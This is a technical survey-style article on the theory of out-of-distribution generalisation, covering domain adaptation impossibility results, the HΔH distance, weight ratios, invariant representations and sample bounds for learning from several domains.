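# Out-of-distribution generalisation without labels from the target distribution

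## The learning problem and the kinds of access to the target

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained predictor to give correct answers on inputs from a different population than its training examples. It is studied in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from a finite set of examples, and is a practical concern for anyone who trains a model in one place and uses it in another. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe a spam filter that is trained on a corporate mailbox and then moved to the same user's home computer, where it may well treat personal letters as spam because it was trained only on professional ones. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, begin with diagnostic tools that rich medical centres build using their own patients' data and that perform worse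 at other hospitals. The cause may be differences in diet or genes, or a different batch of the chemicals used to collect specimens.

Collecting labels from the new population and retraining could repair either system, but this is often impossible or too expensive. The question is therefore how much a learner can achieve without those labels, and how much a few would help.

### Errors, classes and guarantees

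The theory mostly treats the simplest case, in which every input x has one of two labels, 0 or 1. A prediction rule assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The labelled training examples come from the *source distribution*, P, and the cases on which the rule needs to predict well come from the *target distribution*, Q. Both are distributions over pairs of an input and its label. A *target label* is the correct label for an input from Q. A rule's *source error* is the probability that it mislabels a random draw from P, and its *target error* is the same probability for Q.

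A learner needs to restrict the rules it considers, because if every possible rule were allowed, the labels it has seen would carry no information about any other input. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules that the learner searches, or the set that theorists compare its answer against. One very small class is the set of thresholds on a line, where the rule with threshold t outputs 1 if x < t and 0 if x ≥ t.

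The usual measure of a class's richness is its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold assigns 0 to the left of two points and 1 to the right one. Thresholds therefore have d = 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and upright rectangles in the plane have d = 4.

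In the *realisable* case some rule in H makes no errors at all. In the *agnostic* case nobody assumes that such a rule exists, and the learner only has to come close to the best rule in the class. A guarantee then takes the form that Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give it:

Pr[ target error of the learned rule ≤ smallest target error in H + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

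The tolerance ε allows for the details of the distribution that a finite sample always misses. The failure probability δ covers the chance of a very unrepresentative sample. Because the true pair of distributions is unknown, the guarantee has to hold for every pair P and Q that the assumptions allow.

The *joint error* λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. It can be large even when H contains a perfect rule for each distribution. Suppose H contains only the rules "always 1" and "always 0", every source label is 1 and every target label is 0. Each rule then has error 0 on one distribution and error 1 on the other, so λ = 1.

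Ordinary learning theory assumes that the training distribution P and the target distribution Q are the same, and its proofs depend on this assumption. If a rule has error above ε, each training example exposes a mistake with probability greater than ε, so the rule fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). For thresholds in the realisable case, ln(2/δ)/ε labelled examples are enough, so about 106 give an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. These results require a rule to be as likely to make a mistake on a training example as in use, which is no longer guaranteed when P and Q differ. A rule that is right on everything P produces and wrong on everything Q produces will fit any number of training examples. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that most statistical learning guarantees assume an unchanged environment,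 and calls this unrealistic for many applications.

### A threshold that the source data do not reveal

A simple example shows the difficulty. In both the source and the target, a threshold rule labels an input 1 exactly when it is at most t, where t is between 1 and 2. Source inputs are uniform on the interval [0,1], so every source label is 1. Target inputs are uniform on [1,2]. The learner knows all of this except t.

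Most of the conditions that favour learning hold here. The class has VC dimension 1, the problem is realisable, the true rule makes no errors on either distribution (so λ = 0), and the learner can have unlimited source examples. Yet every t from 1 to 2 fits those examples perfectly. If the learner chooses a threshold s, it mislabels exactly the target inputs between s and t, so its target error is |s − t|. The best fixed choice is therefore s = 1.5, which has a worst-case error of 0.5 when t is 1 or 2, the same error expected from labelling each input by a coin toss.

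A rule that is not a threshold does no better. Almost every target label is 0 if t = 1 and 1 if t = 2. Whatever a rule outputs on a given target input is wrong in exactly one of these two cases, so its two target errors add up to 1 and the larger is at least 0.5. Unlabelled target inputs do not change this result, because they are uniform on [1,2] whatever the value of t, which the learner already knew. Ben-David and colleagues prove general impossibility results in the same way, using two targets that a learner without target labels cannot tell apart.

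### Five kinds of access

How bad this is depends on what the learner can get from the target. The possibilities run roughly from less to more.

| Access to the target | What the learner receives | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| None | Labelled examples from one or more sources | Domain generalisation; "zero-shot" use |
| Unlabelled inputs | The above, plus inputs from Q without labels | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
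| A random sample of labels | The above, plus labels for some randomly drawn target inputs | Supervised or few-shot adaptation |
| Chosen label queries | The correct output for inputs that the learner picks | Active learning |
| Queries during deployment | The correct output for the current input, on request, while the system is already in use | Asking for help; learning with a mentor |

Papers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. Redko and colleagues use "transfer learning" for the whole field and allow a few target labels in "domain adaptation". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use "transfer learning" only when the learner has unlabelled data from earlier domains and labelled data from the new one. They distinguish the table's first two rows strictly, since in domain generalisation no data of any kind from the test domain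 is available in training. Training usually draws on several source domains, such as several hospitals, in the hope that whatever stays constant across them will stay constant in the next.

"Zero-shot" usually means that the user gives a large pretrained model a description of a task but no worked examples. The term doesn't specify what was in the model's training corpus. A corpus that covers much of the web may contain inputs like the target's, perhaps with their labels. Zero-shot use belongs in the first row only if the corpus contains no target data, which is often hard to establish.

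Unlabelled target inputs show the learner where its errors will count, which can matter a good deal when no rule in the class is right everywhere. Ben-David gives a case in which many rules are equally good on the source, and the best choice for the target depends on which half of a region contains more of the target inputs. The learner can find this out from unlabelled target inputs but not from source data. Unlabelled inputs do not supply the labelling, however. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner unlimited unlabelled inputs and shows that, with no assumption linking source to target, the extra inputs only improve its knowledge of which inputs occur.

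How useful labels are depends on how the labelled inputs are chosen. In a random sample, many labels may fall on inputs the learner was already sure about. A learner that chooses its own queries can focus on the inputs it is unsure about, and in the threshold example it can halve the range of possible t with each query. During deployment, the learner can't choose its inputs. It can only decide whether to ask about the current one, and any mistake it makes without asking has real consequences. The last row of the table is therefore not simply a stronger version of the fourth. Its advantage is that the learner can still get help when it meets an unfamiliar input.

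Besides access to the target, Ben-David lists two other things that define a problem of this kind: the assumed relation between source and target, and the learner's prior knowledge of the task. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) illustrates how these interact, using points in the plane as inputs. The learner knows that one of the two coordinates is enough to classify source and target correctly, and that target points lie close to source points along this coordinate, but it does not know which coordinate it is.

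In one version of the problem, the horizontal coordinate classifies the source badly, so source data alone are enough to identify the vertical one. In a second version, both coordinates classify the source well, but the target points lie far from any source point along the horizontal coordinate, so unlabelled target inputs are enough to rule it out. In a third, symmetric version, both coordinates classify the source well and the target points lie near source points along each, but the two coordinates imply conflicting labels for the target. The learner then needs target labels to choose between them, but only a few, because there are just two candidates.

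### What changes between source and target

A distribution shift can change the inputs or the rule that labels them. Under *covariate shift*, only the distribution of inputs changes. The distribution of correct labels for any given input stays the same, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Redko and colleagues' example of two mailboxes fits this description if both users mean the same thing by spam. In their contrasting case, the mailbox stays the same but the task changes from detecting spam to detecting hoaxes. This changes the labelling rule, so a message's old label may now be wrong. If the rule can change without limit, source labels may have no bearing on the target.

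The threshold example shows why assuming covariate shift does not solve most of the problem. The example satisfies the assumption, since one rule labels every input, but source and target inputs coincide at most at the single point 1. The assumption helps only with inputs that both distributions can produce. It lets the learner carry a label from source to target, but it supplies no labels for inputs the source never produces. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the support of the source, the region from which it can produce examples. Even a source with infinitely many possible inputs can miss the ones on which two candidate rules disagree, and then no amount of sampling from it can distinguish the rules.

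### Possible, guaranteed, verified

Discussions of this subject often treat three questions as one: whether a learner can succeed on the target distribution, whether anyone can guarantee beforehand that it will, and whether anyone can check that it has.

Success is often possible. The learner that guesses 1.5 is exactly right if t is 1.5, and its error is at most 0.1 for a fifth of the possible thresholds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues begin by observing that many models seem to generalise effortlessly to targets quite unlike their training data, although the theory rarely guarantees high accuracy there. These two facts are compatible because a worst-case bound covers every target that the assumptions allow, while a model is deployed on only one of them.

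A guarantee is a claim about all of those targets. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) treats the problem as unsolvable without assumptions on the task, and describes research in the area as a search for assumptions that real problems approximately satisfy. Dwork and colleagues explain that if all the observed populations are identical and the next one differs markedly, there is little reason to expect the lessons to carry over. A guarantee can also hold without being useful. Han and colleagues study predictors that may return several candidate labels, and a predictor that always returns every label is never wrong but gives no information about which label is correct.

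Most guarantees are conditional, so they do not answer the third question. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) points out that the standard bounds on target error include the joint error λ, which cannot in general be estimated without target labels. A user may therefore be unable to tell from a valid bound whether the predictor works.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that without target labels, checking a finished predictor is no easier than finding a good one. Even an auditor who knows the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the target's labelling. In the threshold example, the error of the guess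 1.5 could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the auditor cannot narrow that range. With target labels, the auditor can estimate the error directly. By a standard bound, about 1,060 randomly drawn labelled target examples are enough to measure the error of any single fixed rule to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however rich the class it came from.

A learner can use a method that is certain to reach the correct rule eventually, and already have that rule, without ever being able to rule out the others from the data. Yang and colleagues give an example with rules that label the positive integers. One rule labels every integer 0, and each of the others labels a single integer 1 and the rest 0. The learner sees the labels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assumes the all-zero rule until a label of 1 appears, when it switches to the rule that matches. It ends with the correct rule whichever one is true.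 If the all-zero rule is true, the learner is correct from the start, but after any finite number of labels infinitely many other rules still fit, each with its single 1 at an integer the learner hasn't reached.

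## Proofs that unlabelled target data are not enough

Unlabelled target inputs are often easy to collect. The owner of the home mailbox has thousands of messages but hasn't marked which are spam. Many methods therefore train on labelled source data and use unlabelled target inputs to adjust the result. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can come with a guarantee under either of two natural pairs of the assumptions researchers usually made.

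They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions in the source and target, and a small joint error λ, meaning that some single rule in the class does well on both. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a small joint error are together enough, even for a learner that ignores the target inputs and just fits the source. It remained open whether a learner that also used the target inputs could succeed under covariate shift with only one of these two assumptions.

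### How similar two sets of inputs are

To measure similarity, Ben-David and colleagues look only at events that matter to the hypothesis class H, namely the sets of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. The *HΔH distance* (read "H delta H") is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any such set:

d(P, Q) = 2 · sup | P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′) |, over all pairs of rules h, h′ in H

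The HΔH distance ranges from 0 to 2, though some papers drop the factor of 2. Redko and colleagues note that when the loss counts errors, half this distance equals the "discrepancy distance" of other papers.

Two thresholds disagree exactly on the inputs between them, so for thresholds the HΔH distance is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. In the running example, the source never produces an input between 1 and 2 and the target always does, so the distance is 2. The distance is attractive as a measure of risk because a learner can estimate it from unlabelled samples alone, and the number of samples it needs depends on the VC dimension and not on the two distributions.

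### Two labellings and one set of data

The proofs use pairs of problems that the learner cannot tell apart. In one construction, 2n points lie on a line and are numbered from the left. Source inputs are uniform on the n even-numbered points and all have label 0. Target inputs are uniform on the n odd-numbered points and all have label 1. The hypothesis class consists of threshold functions that assign 1 to points left of the threshold and 0 to points right of it.

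Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both distributions. The two input distributions are also very similar. Odd and even points alternate within any interval, so their counts differ by at most one. The interval's probabilities under P and Q therefore differ by at most 1/n, and the HΔH distance is 2/n.

The joint error, however, is nearly 1. A threshold with k ≥ 1 target points on its left also has at least k − 1 source points on its left. It mislabels those source points and the n − k target points on its right, so its source and target errors add up to at least (k − 1)/n + (n − k)/n = 1 − 1/n. A threshold just to the right of the first target point achieves this sum, and a threshold with no target points on its left has a sum of 1. With n = 1,000, the distance is 0.002 and the joint error is 0.999. The figures in the original paper differ by constants. Any threshold that fits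 the source perfectly is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target.

The argument so far covers only learners that fit the source with a threshold. To cover every learner, Ben-David and colleagues add a second problem with the same inputs and the same source labels, but with every target label equal to 0. The rule "always 0" then has no error on either distribution, so λ = 0. A learner without target labels receives the same data in both problems, namely even-numbered points labelled 0 and odd-numbered points with no label. Whatever rule it outputs, its target errors on the two problems add up to 1, as in the running example, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

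The rule depends on the random sample, but every sample gives a rule with a target error of at least 1/2 in at least one of the two problems. We can therefore group the samples by the problem in which this happens, putting a sample in either group if it happens in both. Each sample is equally probable in both problems, so one of the groups has probability at least 1/2. In that group's problem, the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

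The general theorem covers any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which includes every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite input space. For every ε > 0, there are source and target input distributions within HΔH distance ε of each other for which every learner can fail. Specifically, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling that satisfies covariate shift gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The two input distributions are the same for every learner, and only the labelling depends on the learner and the sample sizes. Covariate shift and close input distributions are therefore not enough to guarantee low target error, even if the learner collects more data of the same kind.

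Covariate shift plus a small joint error is not enough either. In the running example λ is 0, but a learner without target labels cannot tell a hidden threshold of 1 from one of 2. Ben-David and colleagues prove the same conclusion as before, assuming that λ, rather than the distance, is at most ε. The theorem holds for any class that, on some part of the input space, contains at least three rules nested like thresholds, with each rule's region of 1s containing the previous one's. Linear separators through the origin also meet this condition.

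Together with the earlier positive result, these theorems show that assuming covariate shift can't replace either of the other two assumptions and is unnecessary when both of them hold. Covariate shift constrains only the labels of inputs that occur in both the source and the target. When there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input rarely appears in both (few emails are identical word for word), so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with the assumption.

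The alternating points also show that assuming a small joint error, λ, gives the learner the information about target labels that it lacked. One of the two problems has λ = 0.999 and the other has λ = 0, so a learner that could assume a small λ would know which problem it faced.

### Reweighting the source

A learner can use unlabelled target inputs to reweight the source examples as well as to measure distance. If the source contains only a few examples of the kind that makes up most of the target, the learner can count those examples more heavily. In the version that Ben-David and colleagues examine, the learner gives each source example a non-negative weight, chosen so that the weighted source inputs are as close as possible to the target inputs in HΔH distance. It then picks the rule with the smallest weighted error.

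They give two examples, one in which reweighting works perfectly and one in which it fails completely. Let source inputs be uniform on [0,1], with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. Target inputs are uniform on [0.9,1]. The class is again the thresholds, and none fits the source exactly. The best has its threshold at 0.7 and errs only on the last tenth of the source, while "always 1" errs on a fifth. With enough data, ordinary training therefore chooses a threshold near 0.7 and labels the whole target 0. Reweighting moves nearly all the weight to source examples above 0.9, which have label 1, so the reweighted learner labels the whole target 1.

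| True target labels | HΔH distance | Joint error λ | Target error, ordinary training | Target error, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| All 0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner has the same data in both rows, so it cannot determine from them whether to reweight. Reweighting effectively assumes that source labels close to the target inputs are correct for the target.

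The second row breaks covariate shift, which reweighting assumes, because an input such as 0.95 has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. The proof of the joint-error theorem avoids this by using the alternating points again. Within the last tenth of the line, source inputs occupy the even-numbered points and target inputs the odd-numbered ones, so no input has two labels. No interval can separate the two sets of points by much, and reweighting still fails just as badly.

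### When the source covers the target

All of these constructions keep source and target inputs apart, at least at the finest scale, so one might reasonably doubt that the results apply to data that overlap. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the separation is only for clarity, and that giving every missing input a tiny probability would not change the phenomenon. If each source example has a one-in-a-billion chance of being one of the target's points, a million labelled examples will contain none of them 99.9% of the time. This only partly answers the objection, because it assumes a limited sample and makes source examples extremely rare exactly where target examples are common. With unlimited source data, a learner would eventually see the labels it needs.

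Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, give a much stronger reply. They measure overlap by the *weight ratio*, the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over a family of events, excluding events with zero target probability. The pointwise weight ratio uses single inputs as the events, so a value of 1/2 means that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. This is close to the best one could hope for, since the ratio is 1 only when the two input distributions are identical.

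They also assume covariate shift, and they let the learner know a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for the target. In ordinary learning such a problem is about as easy as any. Yet for every finite set X of possible inputs there is such a class for which, as Ben-David states the theorem, no algorithm can reach target error ε with confidence 1 − δ on every problem of this kind if

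s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

where s is the number of labelled source examples, t is the number of unlabelled target inputs, |X| is the number of possible inputs, and ε + δ is below 1/2. Records made up of 40 yes-or-no answers have about 10^12 possible values. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner then needs about 775,000 samples in total. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels the requirement exceeds 10^117.

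A simple problem with the same properties explains the square root. Source inputs are uniform on X. Half of the inputs, chosen at random, have label 1 and the rest have label 0. The target is uniform on one of these halves, so its labels are all the same. The class contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", so one target label would identify the correct one. The weight ratio is 1/2. The HΔH distance is 0, because the two rules disagree everywhere on X, and P and Q both give X probability 1.

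Without target labels, the learner has to find a target input that also appears among its labelled source examples. Until it does, its data contain almost no information about which half the target occupies. A given source input and target input match with probability 1/|X|, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, as in the birthday problem, so the learner needs on the order of √|X| samples. For example, if there are 10^12 possible inputs and the learner splits 775,000 samples evenly between source and target, it has about 1.5 × 10^11 pairs, and the expected number of matches is only 0.15.

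The same calculation shows that unlabelled target inputs can be useful when the source does cover the target. A thousand labelled source examples and three billion unlabelled target inputs would give three coincidences on average. Ben-David and Urner prove a general version of this result. In some settings they nearly match the lower bound with mostly unlabelled samples, and the learner needs only as many source labels as the VC dimension would ordinarily require. Unlabelled inputs can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but only if there are enormously many of them. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, concludes that reweighting in general requires unrealistically large training samples.

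The result is very different if some rule in the class makes no errors on the source, rather than on the target. Under covariate shift with a pointwise weight ratio of C, no input is more than 1/C times as probable in the target as in the source, so any rule's target error is at most its source error divided by C. Ordinary training with enough labelled source examples can therefore make both errors as low as the learner likes. For thresholds with C = 1/2, about 60 labelled source examples give a source error of at most 5% with 90% confidence, and hence a target error of at most 10%, without any target data.

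This argument gives no useful bound in the problem of the hidden halves. Each of the two rules errs on half the source, and doubling 0.5 gives a bound of 1. Even if a simple rule fits the target, the source labels can be arbitrarily irregular, and they are the only labels the learner receives.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) summarises the usual requirement as covariate shift plus either overlapping inputs or a labelling function of known parametric form. A known form may still not be enough, as in the running example.

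### Making source and target look alike

Many deep learning methods try to remove the distance between the source and target input distributions by changing how inputs are represented. A neural network converts each input into a *representation*, a list of numbers that the final classifier uses. The network is trained to give representations the same distribution in source and target while keeping the source error low. In one well-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network is trained to distinguish source representations from target ones, and the main network is trained to make them hard to distinguish.

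Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that a learner can achieve both aims perfectly and still get every target label wrong. In their example, source inputs are uniform on [−1,0], and those in the right half have label 1. Target inputs are uniform on [1,2], and those in the left half have label 1. A rule that assigns label 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both domains perfectly, so λ is 0 if the hypothesis class contains intervals.

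Now let the representation add 1 to each source input and subtract 1 from each target input. Both distributions become uniform on [0,1], so no test can distinguish them. But source inputs now have label 1 when they are above 0.5, while target inputs have label 1 when they are below 0.5. Any classifier that uses this representation is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the two distributions. Its source and target errors add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. The representation has raised the joint error from 0 to 1.

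The problem would have been solved if the network had instead sent each target input x to 2 − x, which flips the target interval before moving it. The two distributions again match exactly, and this time the labels match as well. Unlabelled data give no reason to prefer flipping to sliding. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, construct a similar case with clouds of points in the plane, where two representations achieve the training objective equally well but only one gives good target predictions. They also prove that when the source error is zero and the alignment is perfect, the target error equals the probability that the source and target labelling rules disagree within the representation, which the learner can't measure without target labels.

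Matching the source and target distributions of a representation also forces errors whenever the labels occur in different proportions. Suppose 10% of source labels and 90% of target labels are 1. If the representation has the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses it outputs 1 equally often in both. Its error rate on each is at least the difference between how often it outputs 1 and how often 1 is correct, so the two error rates add up to at least 80%. A classifier with no source errors would therefore be wrong on at least 80% of the target.

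Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target label proportions, and d_features is the same distance between the representations. This distance measures how far apart two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. It is loose: for the 10% and 90% case with perfect matching, it gives about 0.27, well below 0.8. It is also zero whenever the label proportions agree. They agree in the sliding example, where the errors add up to 1, so equal proportions don't guarantee success. But the bound holds for any algorithm that classifies from a shared representation, so *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes methods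 that match representations and minimise source error as "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training DANN on three digit image datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN), in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. Across four pairings of source and target, the method helped at first, with target accuracy rising quickly for fewer than ten iterations. Target accuracy then declined gradually while training accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory but is modest evidence for it, because the networks were small and the slow decline could have other causes, such as overfitting to the source.

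### Worst cases and typical tasks

All the impossibility theorems above concern the worst problem that the assumptions allow. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that this puts too much weight on problems that are hard but rare. They replace the set of allowed problems with a probability distribution over problems, where each draw gives a source distribution, a target distribution and a labelling rule. The learner knows this probability distribution but not which problem was drawn. They judge a learner by its target error averaged over all draws.

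The best learner in this setting uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each label is for each target input, given the data, and outputs the more probable label. In the running example, if every threshold from 1 to 2 is equally probable, the best learner places its threshold at 1.5. Its average error is 0.25, half the worst-case figure, even with unlimited source examples and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. So the difficulty does not come entirely from assuming the worst threshold.

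Dong and colleagues analyse a version of this example where both the threshold and the target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. When the source covers only inputs outside that range, the average error is again 0.25. When the source extends inwards as far as −0.5 and 0.5, the average error falls to about 0.06, because half the time the threshold lies where the source data reveal it, and otherwise it lies in a narrower gap. The transfer exponent, a worst-case measure of difficulty, is infinite in both versions and so does not reflect the improvement. They instead propose the average entropy of the target labels given the data, which measures in bits how uncertain those labels remain. This entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.36 between the two versions, and they use it to derive a lower bound on the error of every learner.

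Their other examples show that a lack of overlap can be harmless. In one, inputs lie on a circle and the labelling rule is a straight line through its centre. If the source covers one quarter of the circle and the target covers the opposite quarter, source labels determine every target label, since opposite points lie on opposite sides of the line. If the target covers a neighbouring quarter instead, the lowest achievable average error is 0.125, even though that quarter is nearer to the source.

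In another example, the learner knows that the boundary between the labels passes through the midpoint of the target inputs, wherever they lie. Unlabelled target inputs then locate the boundary, and one source label shows which side is which. The best possible error is 0, although the HΔH distance is large and the transfer exponent is infinite. This doesn't contradict Ben-David and colleagues, whose theorems assume no such link between where the target inputs lie and how they are labelled.

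The average-case results depend on the odds that the learner starts with. If the two labellings of the alternating points are equally probable, every learner has an average target error of exactly 1/2, because its errors on the two labellings add up to 1. If one labelling has a probability of 99%, a learner that always chooses it has an average error of 1%. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the odds. Someone who has watched a diagnostic tool move between many hospitals may have a sound basis for such odds, but someone moving it for the first time probably doesn't. A low average error also doesn't guarantee a low error on a particular problem. In the running example, the guess of 1.5 has an error above 0.4 for a fifth of the possible thresholds.

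The worst-case theorems also do not determine a particular model's error rate on a particular target. They show that every learner fails on some allowed problem, but not that there is a single problem on which every learner fails. In each pair of problems above, some fixed rule is perfect on one of the two. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for people and animals as well as machines.

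The theorems show that a model is not guaranteed to keep working just because the new inputs look like the old ones and the correct labels have not changed. A guarantee also needs an assumption that connects source labels to target labels. Ben-David and colleagues ask that this assumption be mathematically precise, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and something an expert in the subject can judge to be true or false. They thought very few of the assumptions in use met all three demands. The assumption of a small joint error meets the first two, but a radiologist would struggle to say whether a given class of neural networks contains a rule with low error at both of two hospitals.

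## Learning from several domains with no target data

With labelled records from fifty hospitals, a developer can check whether any single rule does well at all of them and see which patterns in the data change from one hospital to the next. Domain generalisation uses this variety to make up for having neither labels nor inputs from a new hospital. How well that works depends on how the fifty hospitals are related to the new one. Below, a *domain* is one distribution over inputs and their labels, such as the patients of one hospital, and k is the number of source domains.

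### Domains drawn at random

In the most favourable case, the sources and the target are independent random draws from a single distribution over domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, worked out how many source domains are then enough. They treat domains much as ordinary learning theory treats examples. A rule passes on a domain if its error there is at most some threshold τ, such as 0.3, and the goal is to learn a rule that passes on all but a small fraction γ of new domains. They assume that some rule in H has error slightly below τ on practically every domain. This extends the assumption of a small joint error from two domains to a whole family.

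The number of domains needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, G, which is modelled on the VC dimension. The class H *shatters* a set of domains, at threshold τ and with margin η, if for every subset there is a rule in H with error below τ − η on each domain in the subset and above τ on each of the others. To shatter two hospitals, H must contain a rule that is good at both, a rule that is bad at both, and for each hospital a rule that is good only there. G is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. If G is large, a rule that does well at the hospitals in the sample may have any pattern of success and failure at the rest.

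The learner in their theorem picks the rule whose worst error across the observed domains is smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of new domains on which this rule fails is at most of the order of

(G · log²k + log(1/δ)) / k

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. It applies to a slightly stricter error threshold, and they sometimes have to add a few artificial domains to the family. A learner therefore needs roughly G/γ domains. If G is 10 and the learner may fail on 5% of new domains, it needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

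G is at most about d · log(1/η), so every class with a finite VC dimension can be learned in this sense. G can exceed d, since even thresholds can shatter four domains with a margin of 0.01. It can also be far smaller than d. Suppose every hospital is so close to one of N reference hospitals that no rule's error differs between the two by more than η/2. If a rule's error is below τ − η at one hospital, its error is below τ at every other hospital near the same reference. A shattered set can then contain at most one hospital near each reference, so G is at most N.

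In the running example, suppose 99 of every 100 domains have inputs between 0 and 1, and the remaining one has inputs between 1 and 2, where the hidden threshold t lies. A random sample of fifty domains misses the rare kind about 60% of the time, and the learner then has no data to locate t. The guarantee still holds because the rare kind makes up only 1% of future domains, but it offers little protection to the people in those domains.

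### Domains with no assumed relation

Hospitals that supply training data are rarely a random sample. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues therefore let an adversary choose both the sources and the target, instead of assuming they are drawn at random. No learner can then guarantee a low target error, because the adversary could choose fifty identical sources, which give no more information about the target than one does.

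They replace the absolute promise with a relative one. Each source eliminates the rules in H whose error on it exceeds a limit β. The learner's rule then has to do about as well, on every possible target, as the worst of the rules that survive:

target error of the learned rule ≤ largest target error of any surviving rule + ε

The only assumption is that some rule in H has error at most α < β on every source, which ensures that at least one rule survives. That rule may perform poorly on the target. The benchmark is the worst survivor because, without an assumption that links sources to targets, the source data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another.

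The strength of the guarantee depends on which sources the learner has. In the running example with β = 0.1, every threshold from 0.9 to 2 survives. The worst of them has a target error of at least 0.5 wherever t lies, so the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. Adding copies of the original source would not change this. But if t is 1.5 and we add a source with inputs uniform on [1.4, 1.6], every surviving threshold lies within 0.02 of t and has a target error of at most 0.02.

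Dwork and colleagues also consider a relaxed version, which keeps a rule if it exceeds β on at most a fraction γ of the sources. The table gives the total number of labelled source examples that the hardest classes require, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at a fixed confidence level. The figures use α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and d = 100, with γ = 0.1 in the relaxed version.

| A rule survives if its error is at most β on | Examples needed | k = 50 | k = 500 |
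|---|---|---|---|
| every source | β/(β − α)² · k · d | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| at least 90% of sources | β/(β − α)² · d/γ | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The factor β/(β − α)², which is 40 here, comes from having to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. The factor k is more surprising, because the requirement would grow with k + d rather than k times d if the learner only had to do well on the fifty sources themselves.

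Their hard case shows where the multiplication comes from. Each input is a list of yes-or-no features, and each rule in H outputs one of them. One feature, the good one, has error α on every source. Every other feature also has error α on all the sources but one, where its error is just above β. On the target, the good feature always equals the label and the others are coin tosses. To find the good feature, the learner has to rule out each of the others using data from the one source where it fails, and data from the remaining 49 sources don't help with that. The requirement holds even though a perfect rule for the target exists, and in the worst case it holds even if the learner has a small sample of target labels.

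Under the relaxed version, the learner must reject a rule only if the rule fails on more than 10% of the sources. A learner that samples sources at random will soon find some of those failures, so it doesn't need data from every source, and k drops out of the bound. However, more rules survive. In the case just described, each bad feature fails on only 2% of the sources, so all of them survive, and the worst is wrong on half the target. Reducing the data from 200,000 examples to 40,000 is therefore worthwhile only if rules that work at 90% of hospitals can be trusted at a new one.

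That trust has a basis in one case, when the sources are random draws. Then, with high probability, every rule that passes the relaxed test has an error noticeably above β on at most about a fraction γ of new domains, plus a term that shrinks as k grows relative to G. For fixed margins and a fixed γ, the number of labelled examples needed depends on d rather than on k times d, but the number of domains, such as hospitals, still has to grow with G.

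### Why pooling is hard to beat

The simplest way to learn from several domains is to pool all the examples, ignoring which domain each came from, and choose the rule that makes the fewest training errors. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. Many other methods use the domain labels, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none reliably beat well-tuned pooling on benchmarks.

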